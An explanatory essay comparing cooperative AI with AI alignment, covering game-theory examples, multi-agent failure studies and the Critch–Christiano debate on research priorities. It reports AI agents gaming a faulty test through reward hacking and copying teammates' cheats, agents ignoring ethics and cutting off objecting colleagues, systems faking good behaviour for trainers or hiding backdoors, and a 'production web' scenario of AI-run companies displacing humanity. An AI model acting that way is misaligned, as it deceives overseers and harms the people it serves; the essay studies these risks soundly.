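# Cooperative AI and AI alignment: how they relate and what critics dispute

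## What is cooperative AI, and how does it differ from alignment?

Cooperative AI is AI research aimed at helping agents, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. Its problems range from self-driving cars merging in heavy traffic to governments preparing for a pandemic. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They urged a precise scope for it because they feared the term would otherwise expand to cover related ones such as "aligned AI" and "beneficial AI". Alignment research mostly asks how to make one AI system do what its user or developer wants. Newcomers often struggle to tell the two fields apart. In *Cooperative AI: Three Things That Confused Me as a Beginner*, Tilli (2024) reported still having no final definition of cooperative AI after almost a year of working on it, because people in the field had not agreed on one.

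"Alignment" has several meanings too. The narrow one, which matters most in the debate with cooperative AI, is intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, defined it this way on the podcast AXRP (2021). An intent-aligned assistant can still make mistakes, such as booking a flight to the wrong Birmingham because it misread an email. But it isn't intent-aligned if it knowingly picks a worse flight because the airline pays its maker a commission.

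A principal is the person or organisation an AI system acts for, such as a homeowner whose AI agent negotiates the sale of a house. In a mixed-motive situation, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, the homeowner and a buyer both want the sale to go through, but they want different prices.

### Vertical and horizontal problems

Suppose a buyer and a seller each send an AI agent. Each agent answers to a person whose wishes take priority over its own. Dafoe and colleagues call getting a machine to serve such a person a "vertical" coordination problem, and they leave most of it to alignment research and the study of human-machine interaction. They consider "horizontal" problems central to cooperative AI. These involve several principals, like the buyer and seller, whose preferences all deserve weight and none of whom has priority. Such problems call for bargaining,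 credible communication, trust and commitment, which Dafoe and colleagues think alignment researchers relatively neglect in favour of control.

Alignment researchers try to shape an AI system's preferences, whereas cooperative AI, as Dafoe and colleagues scope it, takes agents' fundamental preferences as given and looks for arrangements that would leave agents with those preferences better off. If alignment fully succeeds, a person and their AI system want the same things, and this pure common interest is an edge case for cooperative AI. The two may still misunderstand each other, but neither has a reason to bluff or break a promise.

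Pure conflict is the opposite extreme, where one side can gain only what the other loses, as in chess. Such situations are relatively rare. In a standard catalogue of 144 games with two players and two moves each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest, and adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up. AI researchers had nevertheless studied pure conflict a good deal. When Dafoe and colleagues sorted multi-agent papers by keyword, they found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough proxy, and the count predates today's language-model agents, but it helps explain why they thought cooperation needed its own field.

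The two fields overlap. Dafoe and colleagues list alignment among the areas that cooperative AI draws on, and research on learning another agent's preferences is useful to both. For them, cooperative AI also includes work that involves no AI agents, such as translation tools that help people cooperate.

### The four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues group most of the research by which of four capabilities it would provide. Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions, how others will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. Communication means sharing information and intentions, which requires a common language and, where interests conflict, a way to overcome mistrust. Commitment means making credible promises or threats. Institutions are the social structures that support the other three, from the convention of driving on one side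 of the road to a legal system.

Their example games show why one capability cannot always substitute for another. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, each gets 1. A hunter who chooses hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone loses 1.2. If *p* is the probability that the partner chooses stag, hunting stag has an expected payoff of *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above roughly 0.55. Both hunters may know all this and prefer the stag, yet still choose hare because they doubt each other. Communication is enough to solve this problem, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

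Talk helps much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the cooperator with −0.5. Each player therefore gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has reason to believe an unenforced promise to cooperate. One player can solve this by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. An institution can reach the same result by changing the game. For instance, if the players meet repeatedly with no fixed end, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) can sustain cooperation, provided that both care enough about later rounds.

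### Counting people and machines

A few months before that paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) had classified research differently. It focused on the risk of human extinction and described the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more machines. It sorted research by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, always naming the humans first. The examples in the table come from its 29 research directions.

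| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | Single/single: learning one user's preferences | Single/multi: making the messages between a user's AI systems readable |
| **Several human stakeholders** | Multi/single: helping a committee agree on plans for a system it shares | Multi/multi: teaching AI systems to respect a social contract among many parties |

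An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution is that united.

Single/single delegation corresponds closely to the vertical problem, and multi/multi delegation contains the horizontal one, but the two schemes don't match everywhere. Dafoe and colleagues' distinction depends on the number of principals, while the grid also counts machines. A company that runs a thousand agents is in the single/multi cell. It has a possibly severe coordination problem but only one principal, and if every agent were perfectly aligned with the company, they would all share a goal. A committee that oversees a single machine is in the multi/single cell, and its members can have a real conflict of interest even though there is no second machine.

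Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" holds that soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will likely have incentives to join in. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the system's creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while rival groups will try to reproduce what they have seen. Critch and Krueger left open whether anyone needs to prepare technically for that world. One reason for optimism is the Montreal Protocol, through which states banned ozone-destroying chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms helped to produce a sudden stock market collapse. Critch and Krueger did not predict which precedent would hold, and argued only that it would be wise to work on multi/multi problems before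 society needs the answers.

Andrew Critch went further in a post later in 2020, separating alignment from AI existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction, or worse. He used alignment to mean getting an AI system to try to do what a person or institution wants (intent alignment) or to succeed in doing it (impact alignment). Neither amounts to existential safety, because both usually concern one stakeholder and one system. Critch worried that people who treat alignment and existential safety as synonyms will overlook ways that solutions to alignment could create new dangers.

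Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Some people use the word for the whole project of making AI develop in line with human values, which makes "alignment is not enough" nearly a contradiction. Critch knew of this broad usage but set it aside, reasoning that AI governance already covers the same territory. Under the narrow usage, the claim is substantive, and people can argue about whether it is true.

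### Cooperative does not mean kind

The players in the games above don't have to care about each other. Cooperative AI in the 2020 sense takes agents' preferences as given and does not aim to make them generous or fair-minded. A selfish agent can cooperate in this sense by finding a good bargain and keeping to it. The result can be lopsided, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head towards each other. If they crash, both get 0, and if both swerve, each gets 1. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other does best to swerve. They avoid the crash, but the committed driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. Dafoe and colleagues knew that cooperative skills are close to coercive ones, and they wanted research on the downsides.

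The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, now uses a wider definition. Its course page, *What is Cooperative AI?*, describes a field devoted to improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. The field covers both risks from interactions among AI systems and the use of AI to help people cooperate. That description would fit the 2020 paper, but the foundation's funding priorities have changed more. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a high-priority funding area, the foundation asks for research on what AI systems tend to do, as distinct from what they can do, and gives spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples. Those tendencies are close to preferences, which the 2020 paper took as given, so trying to train spite out of an agent resembles alignment work.

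However, the same Cooperative AI Foundation page distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because other agents could exploit a system that always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and few people would deploy one. The foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* adds that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that gets them a good deal to one that always puts the common good first. The foundation also does not want as much cooperation as possible. Its 2024 strategy, signed by its managing director David Norman and its research director Lewis Hammond, explains that the foundation uses the word "control" rather than "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

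The definition of cooperative AI may change again. In *Chief Executive Officer*, a 2026 job advertisement, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that its "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means may need to evolve" because advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. Mixed-motive settings, where the parties are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed, remain the best guide to what belongs in the field. Returning to the beginner's post in a later comment, Tilli favored giving these settings more weight than the post had.

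### Who is involved

Allan Dafoe led the 2020 paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Most of the seven co-authors worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the group prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In May 2021 a commentary in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the foundation's founding page, its initial commitment was $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. The prospective trustees listed on the foundation's 2021 website included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. A more recent list of trustees includes Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield but not Amodei.

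The Cooperative AI Foundation also has links to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict involving advanced AI. Jesse Clifton belonged to both organisations in March 2022, when the foundation hosted a seminar by Clifton and Sammy Martin on differential progress, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Clifton has since become a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the foundation. The center's team page also lists Hammond under 2021.

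In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) confirmed in September that Hammond, who led a 2025 report on the risks of interacting AI systems, is still the foundation's research director. Hadfield chairs the board, and Brigit Goebelbecker, previously at the UK AI Security Institute, was due to start as chief executive in October 2026. The foundation's partners now include Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes their joint fund, which will pay for research on how networks of agents fail and on ways to monitor large populations of agents after deployment.

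## Can AI systems that each serve their own user still cause harm together?

In principle they can, as a two-player game shows. Suppose two neighbouring farmers draw water from the same aquifer, and each lets an AI agent run the pumps. Both agents are perfectly intent-aligned, meaning each tries to do exactly what its own farmer wants. Each agent can hold back or pump freely. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first farmer's payoff and the second is the neighbour's.

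| | Neighbour's agent holds back | Neighbour's agent pumps freely |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer's agent holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First farmer's agent pumps freely** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pumping gets an agent's farmer 5 instead of 3 if the other agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent pumps. So both agents pump, and each farmer gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both agents had held back.

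Neither agent failed its farmer. The payoffs already include everything the farmers care about, including any concern for each other, so more loyal agents would make the same choice. The agents lack a way to bind themselves to a deal, which is a horizontal problem that alignment work on either agent would not solve.

Still, the farmers would have faced the same temptation if they had run the pumps themselves, so the game gives no reason to think that AI agents do worse than people. It also assumes that the agents can't make a binding agreement, which capable AI systems might be good at.

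This harm can occur even when users have similar interests. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) defines welfare regret as, roughly, how far the users fall short of the best result they could have had together. This shortfall can be arbitrarily large even if every user controls their agent perfectly and the agents' preferences are almost identical. It can be this large even in a game with only one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own).

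The traveller's dilemma, a puzzle from economics, illustrates how agents that each serve their own user can leave both users worse off. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both users receive the lower number in dollars. If the numbers differ, the user whose agent named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so their payments never differ by more than $4. If both agents are about to name 100, either one can get its user $101 by naming 99. The other then does better with 98, and so on down to 2, where the users get $2 each. They would still end up with $2 if the ceiling were a million. People who play the game with a small bonus often name high numbers anyway, so proofs like this are a poor guide to how often the harm will occur.

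### Failures outside the textbook

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) collects real and experimental cases and sorts failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents have partly different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Examples include wars, lawsuits, overfishing and the farmers' aquifer. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms those left out, as when sellers' pricing algorithms keep prices high.

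Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving experiment. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on what to do when an emergency vehicle approaches. One copy learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, whereas the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each had learned a good rule. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They think the remaining risk is in situations that leave no time to communicate.

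Conflict may not fade in the same way, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing selfish advantages. Hammond and colleagues cite as evidence GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. If they take too much, the resource collapses for everyone. Of the 15 models tested, even the best kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, though, and poor planning could also explain the failures.

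An everyday example from the same report is closer to the farmers' problem. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. That user gets what they wanted, but if everyone's assistant does this, nobody can find a table.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning AI systems with their principals is not enough, and that safety researchers should put more effort into helping those systems reach jointly beneficial outcomes. They concede that agents can do less when their principals are bitterly opposed. But like Dafoe and colleagues, they consider pure conflict rare, and add that well-meaning people often get drawn into disputes.

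### Conflict that nobody wanted

In 2022, Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examined when aligned agents would start new conflicts as well as carry on their users' existing ones. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They set aside wars that the users want, since better AI design can't remove a user's wish to fight. That left unendorsed conflict, which the users would not have approved on reflection.

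Fighting is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would have preferred to war. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why rational enemies fail to reach one.

Private information is one cause of conflict. Country A may attack because it expects country B to give in quickly, and B may be unable to prove otherwise without exposing its weak points. Sometimes the two sides know enough but can't commit to an agreement. They might agree to draw lots for a holy site, but after the draw the loser has no reason to hand it over. The farmers' agents have this problem too. Finally, the two sides may make incompatible commitments. If each binds itself to accept no less than 60% of a territory, hoping the other will settle for 40%, they end up fighting.

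For intent-aligned systems to get into an unendorsed conflict, two things have to go wrong together:

1. The systems lack some cooperative capability, or they have misunderstood what their principals want from the dispute.
2. Consulting the principals does not prevent the conflict.

The missing capability might be a way to prove what one would settle for. The misunderstanding might be about how bad the principal thinks a trade war would be, or how the principal would want to handle a difficult negotiation. Neither condition is enough to cause harm alone. For example, an agent that underestimates its principal's fear of a trade war does no damage if it checks with the principal before making the threat.

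### Would an aligned AI system ask first?

One objection to the second condition is that an intent-aligned system tries to find out what its principal wants, so it would ask before doing anything irreversible. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni agree that it should ask, but describe several ways in which asking could fail. Developers may already have locked in a design that can't make credible promises, and the principal's advice won't change that. The AI system may have unintentionally distorted its principal's preferences, so that the principal approves something they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may leave the principal unable to step in.

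Speed is another obstacle. In a 2025 interview with Allan Dafoe on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin worried that military brinkmanship could play out in minutes between AI systems, rather than the days or weeks it takes human leaders. Dafoe replied that human review should matter more as the stakes rise, but mentioned the military analyst Paul Scharre's fear of "flash escalation". If waiting for human review could lose a war, governments will be tempted to let their systems act without it.

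Asking also corrects a misunderstanding better than it makes up for a missing capability. If the farmers' agents asked for instructions, each farmer would still have the same reason to tell their agent to pump. Asking would help only if it prompted the farmers to make a deal themselves.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni did not estimate how likely these possible failures are, but they expected people to disagree mainly about the likelihood and scale of such conflicts. The objection is strong when the principal understands a decision and the decision can wait, but much weaker when rivals are racing each other.

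### Would very capable AI systems cooperate anyway?

Dafoe named a more ambitious objection the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that as AI systems approach AGI, they will become good enough at cooperating to solve even global coordination problems. If so, people could concentrate on making AI safe and aligned, and leave the coordination problems to AGI.

Game theory gives the hypothesis some support. Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues. If players know all the relevant facts, can make conditional commitments and can base their choices on a shared random draw, they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the farmers' game, each farmer would get 3 with such commitments.

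AI systems might be able to make such commitments more easily than people can. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a new AI system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Dafoe imagined putting two bargaining agents in a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or a notice that they failed to reach one. The agents could then reveal secrets to each other without giving their principals' rivals an advantage.

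Dafoe nevertheless doubts the hypothesis. People can often read each other because they share a biology and, to a large extent, a culture, while AI systems may have goals that are hard to guess. For example, most people would refuse to bet a company on a coin toss that either doubles its value or destroys it, but an AI system might accept. An AI system that is bargaining also has little reason to let its opponent inspect its internal workings. Even if it allowed this, it could conceal a backdoor, a trigger that completely changes its behaviour.

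Clifton also worries that early AGI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build successors that rivals can inspect and trust. Building these successors could take so long that a system falls dangerously behind. Even two systems that can always keep their word could each commit to taking 60% of the territory. Commitments with fallback clauses, such as an agreed second round of bargaining if the first demands clash, might reduce this danger.

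Dafoe accepts that some cooperative skill will come as a by-product of making AI useful. The dispute is over whether enough will come in time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides some evidence on whether cooperation rises with general ability. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the farmers' game. The models behaved similarly in games of pure coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

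Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Across successive small OpenAI models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while across Google's models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. This counts against the idea that each more capable generation is automatically more cooperative. However, Affonso measured how models tended to act in a game without contracts, not how well they could negotiate a contract. Defecting can also serve the user. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer punish it, and a self-interested user might want that behavior.

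### Is alignment necessary?

Alignment is often called "necessary but not sufficient", but Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also question whether it is necessary. They argue that even if intent alignment fails, developers may still be able to make conflict between AI systems less likely, and so prevent some outcomes that would be worse than extinction. They don't suggest that a world of misaligned AGI would turn out fine.

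In one proposed scenario, a misaligned system starts to behave well at some point in training only because it has worked out what its trainers reward, but its real goal formed earlier. Developers may not know what that goal is, but they may be able to tell whether the early training favoured hurting others.

Developers might train two systems together and keep whichever scores higher. Suppose a system can choose between an action that earns it 8 points and its rival 9, and one that earns it 5 and its rival 2. The first action earns it more points, but only the second lets it beat its rival and be kept. Repeated many times, this rule favours systems that give up points to harm their rivals, which is spite. What the systems come to care about may be only a rough stand-in for the score, such as human approval, but the same pressure trains them to deny it to others. Developers can remove that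 pressure by no longer rewarding systems for beating each other, whether or not they have solved alignment.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni compare this with human evolution. An observer could have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another, even without predicting what they would come to value.

This method has to work early, before the system learns to fake good behavior for its trainers. It is also crude. It might make a misaligned system less spiteful, but it is unlikely to teach it to bargain carefully. One can object that removing unwanted spite is itself a modest form of alignment. On that view, the argument shows that partial alignment is worth having even when full alignment fails.

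### The same models alone and in groups

Several recent experiments compare how a model behaves alone with how copies of it behave when working together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, did this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They set 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was unethical. Ten were consulting jobs based on misconduct that US regulators had penalised. One was to find ways to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The other two were software projects to build a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

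Shen and colleagues gave each task to a single AI agent and to an "AI organization" of agents with different roles. The organizations did better on business goals and worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, they used an AI grader with criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also scored the single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more jobs, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers excluded refusals.

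The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore the ethics of the whole plan. They sometimes stopped emailing colleagues who objected.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The rules forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

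When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams in which agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

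Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

A critic can accept all these numbers and still blame weak alignment of the individual agents. An agent that truly tried to follow its user's instructions would not break them because a teammate had got away with it. Vaid's results give this reading some support. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The other models sometimes cheated even without a team. When Vaid only told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

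Shen and colleagues tested the critic's explanation by repeating their tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap between lone agents and organisations shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. But in the news task, the newer model improved lone agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed at 0.142. GPT models showed no consistent gap. Better training of single models can therefore fix some group failures, but not reliably.

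Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an aligned system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment has to be established again at each level of organisation, but concedes that none of the group studies it reviews establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. These studies refute the practical claim that a developer can test a model alone and trust the result when copies of it form a team, but they can't refute the claim that perfectly aligned agents would behave well together.

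They also barely address the farmers' problem, because the agents in each team worked for the same client or on the same task. *Worse Together* (2026) comes closer because its agents serve different users. Across four environments, separate agents often did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone, although the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the model and the setting. The causes included agents that stopped taking part, unfinished work and requests that never reached the agent. In those cases the agents failed to serve their users, whereas the farmers' agents served theirs perfectly.

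## Should research on cooperation come before work on aligning single systems?

Aligned AI systems may be able to cause harm together, but that isn't enough reason to work on cooperation first, because someone else might solve the cooperation problems anyway, or they might become much easier once aligned AI can help. Much of the argument about priorities goes back to an exchange in 2020 and 2021 between the alignment researchers Andrew Critch, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy.

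In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing fields by how much new work in each would help prevent an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Critch also estimated how neglected each field was and would be by 2030, and called all the scores entirely subjective. The table shows scores out of 10 for six of the fields.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
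|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Working out what people want, so that AI systems can act on it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
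| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Making companies answerable for what their AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Overall, Critch's scores rise more with the number of people a field considers than with the number of machines. Multi-agent reinforcement learning got only 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability got 8 even though Critch classed it as single/single, partly because institutions that can see into each other's AI systems should find it easier to cooperate.

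Critch wanted researchers to prepare for what the public will eventually demand of AI, such as fairness. Lawmakers usually require only what looks technically possible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the necessary methods are ten years away, but less easily if the methods already exist. Computational social choice scored well because Critch expected society to need algorithms that hold other algorithms to account. Preference learning scored badly partly because advertisers already have reason to pay for it.

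In a comment on Critch's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used the same reasoning to defend the low-scoring fields. He pointed out that most public demands will be vague, such as that an AI system must not trick people into thinking it is human. To meet such a demand, developers have to turn it into a training signal and then make sure the behaviour holds up in new situations. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness, and Critch gave both fields a 1.

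### Does alignment research make released systems safer?

Critch's low scores also depend on the premise that companies release an AI system as soon as its reliability passes some threshold. Alignment research would then lead to an earlier release without making the system more reliable on release day, and society would have less time to negotiate treaties on AI. In a reply to the 2020 post, Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

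Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at 0 and would each rise by 10 points a year, but new alignment research makes reliability rise by 15.

| The company releases the system when... | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 50 (Critch) | After 5 years, with reliability 50 | After 3 years and 4 months, with reliability 50 |
| reliability plus speed reaches 100 (Christiano) | After 5 years, with reliability 50 | After 4 years, with reliability 60 |

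The research brings the release forward under both rules. Under Christiano's, the company also ends up with a more reliable, though slower, system.

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Critch later added that the threshold is low, since companies want systems reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, and that this level of reliability may not be enough for a world full of such systems. Neither side had data on how companies decide, and they left the question open. Critch noted that confidentiality agreements cover much of the relevant information.

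Even if Critch is right about the threshold, governments could raise it, and alignment research might help them do so. A commenter called Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques would strengthen demands that companies not sell products that do things nobody wants. Critch makes the same kind of argument for computational social choice. An early release also matters less if society would have wasted the extra time.

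*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* goes further than Critch, describing intent alignment as at best a distraction from aligning AI with society and at worst an obstacle to it, if systems that serve individual users arrive first. But developers can hardly make an AI system respect society's rules unless they can control what it tries to do, and much alignment research is about how to do that.

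### The production web

Kosoy asked for more detailed arguments, and Critch responded with a story. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), companies buy AI software that can do most of their managers' work. Companies that automate less fall behind, so within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the workers. The automated companies trade with one another in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, and regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time everyone sees the danger, the companies are too well defended for anyone to stop them. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

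Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is one example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Critch varied the story so that companies automate their engineers before their managers, or banks automate too, but people die out in every version. Fixing or shutting down one company would not be enough to stop the process. Critch therefore proposed easing the competitive pressure, but also saw value in giving each AI system a strong preference against human extinction.

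Kosoy objected that the story describes ordinary misalignment, because the software doesn't serve the companies' owners. Christiano agreed, since the shareholders end up with nothing and then die, and software that was trying to help them would not have kept going. An aligned chief executive could produce just as much, but would spend the proceeds as the shareholders wanted and warn the board about where things were heading.

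Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and can erode under competition. In his example, companies are run by AI chief executives that at first check in regularly with their boards. The meetings slow the companies down, so each board tells its AI to act without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch sees this failure to agree as the problem to work on.

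Christiano did not accept that such a system was nearly aligned. He saw a system that keeps a board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants as a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system would start out only slightly misaligned, and the boards would cause the damage by rushing. If a check-in took much of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

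### How strong is the pressure?

Christiano also doubted that competition would force companies to give up on human values, because keeping them costs little. He imagined most investors saving 99% of their income while one group saved 95% and spent the rest on making people's lives better. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to its saving rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

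Critch agreed that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run, but he worried that in the early years, groups that care only about power might gain a lead and others might then copy or invest in them. Christiano asked why such groups would get ahead, and the two never settled the question.

Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought that aligned AI would largely prevent the production web. He argued that a handful of governments hold most of the world's power, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. The governments would then have a strong motive to bargain, and would be few enough to do so. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world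 at about 3% at most. These are personal estimates, and Critch gave no calculation for them.

Critch offered a calculation to show why "nearly aligned" might not be good enough. If each of a million systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 4 in 10^44. In a 2020 post, Critch made a similar point about a disaster that any one of a million operations could set off. To be 55% sure of avoiding it, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each operation was safe.

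The arithmetic is correct, but it implies catastrophe only if a single failure is enough to cause one. In the first example, about 100 systems would fail on average, and the other 999,900 might contain the damage. The failures also might not be independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, which makes it more likely that none fail, but also more likely that many fail together. And a system that scores 0.9999 for alignment doesn't necessarily have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something fatal. The example is a good reason not to treat 0.9999 as 1, but it can't show how likely a disaster is.

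### What Critch and Christiano agree on

Despite the gap in their scores, the two agree on several points. Both think that the world would be safer if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that some AI research should aim to make such deals easier. They also accept that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Critch agreed that, for any given release date, better alignment technology would be an improvement. Critch was advising newcomers, especially people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, and did not want alignment researchers to change jobs.

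Christiano and Critch disagree about which work on cooperation is useful. Christiano expects bargaining between reasonably aligned AI systems to look much like bargaining between people. He would therefore rather improve existing institutions, and computer scientists may not be the best people to do that. Critch thinks technical ideas can change how people cooperate, and gave the example of smart contracts, agreements that run automatically on a blockchain.

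The production web would happen only if the companies' software didn't truly serve its owners and the boards couldn't agree to slow down. The story therefore can't show which of these failures researchers should work on first.

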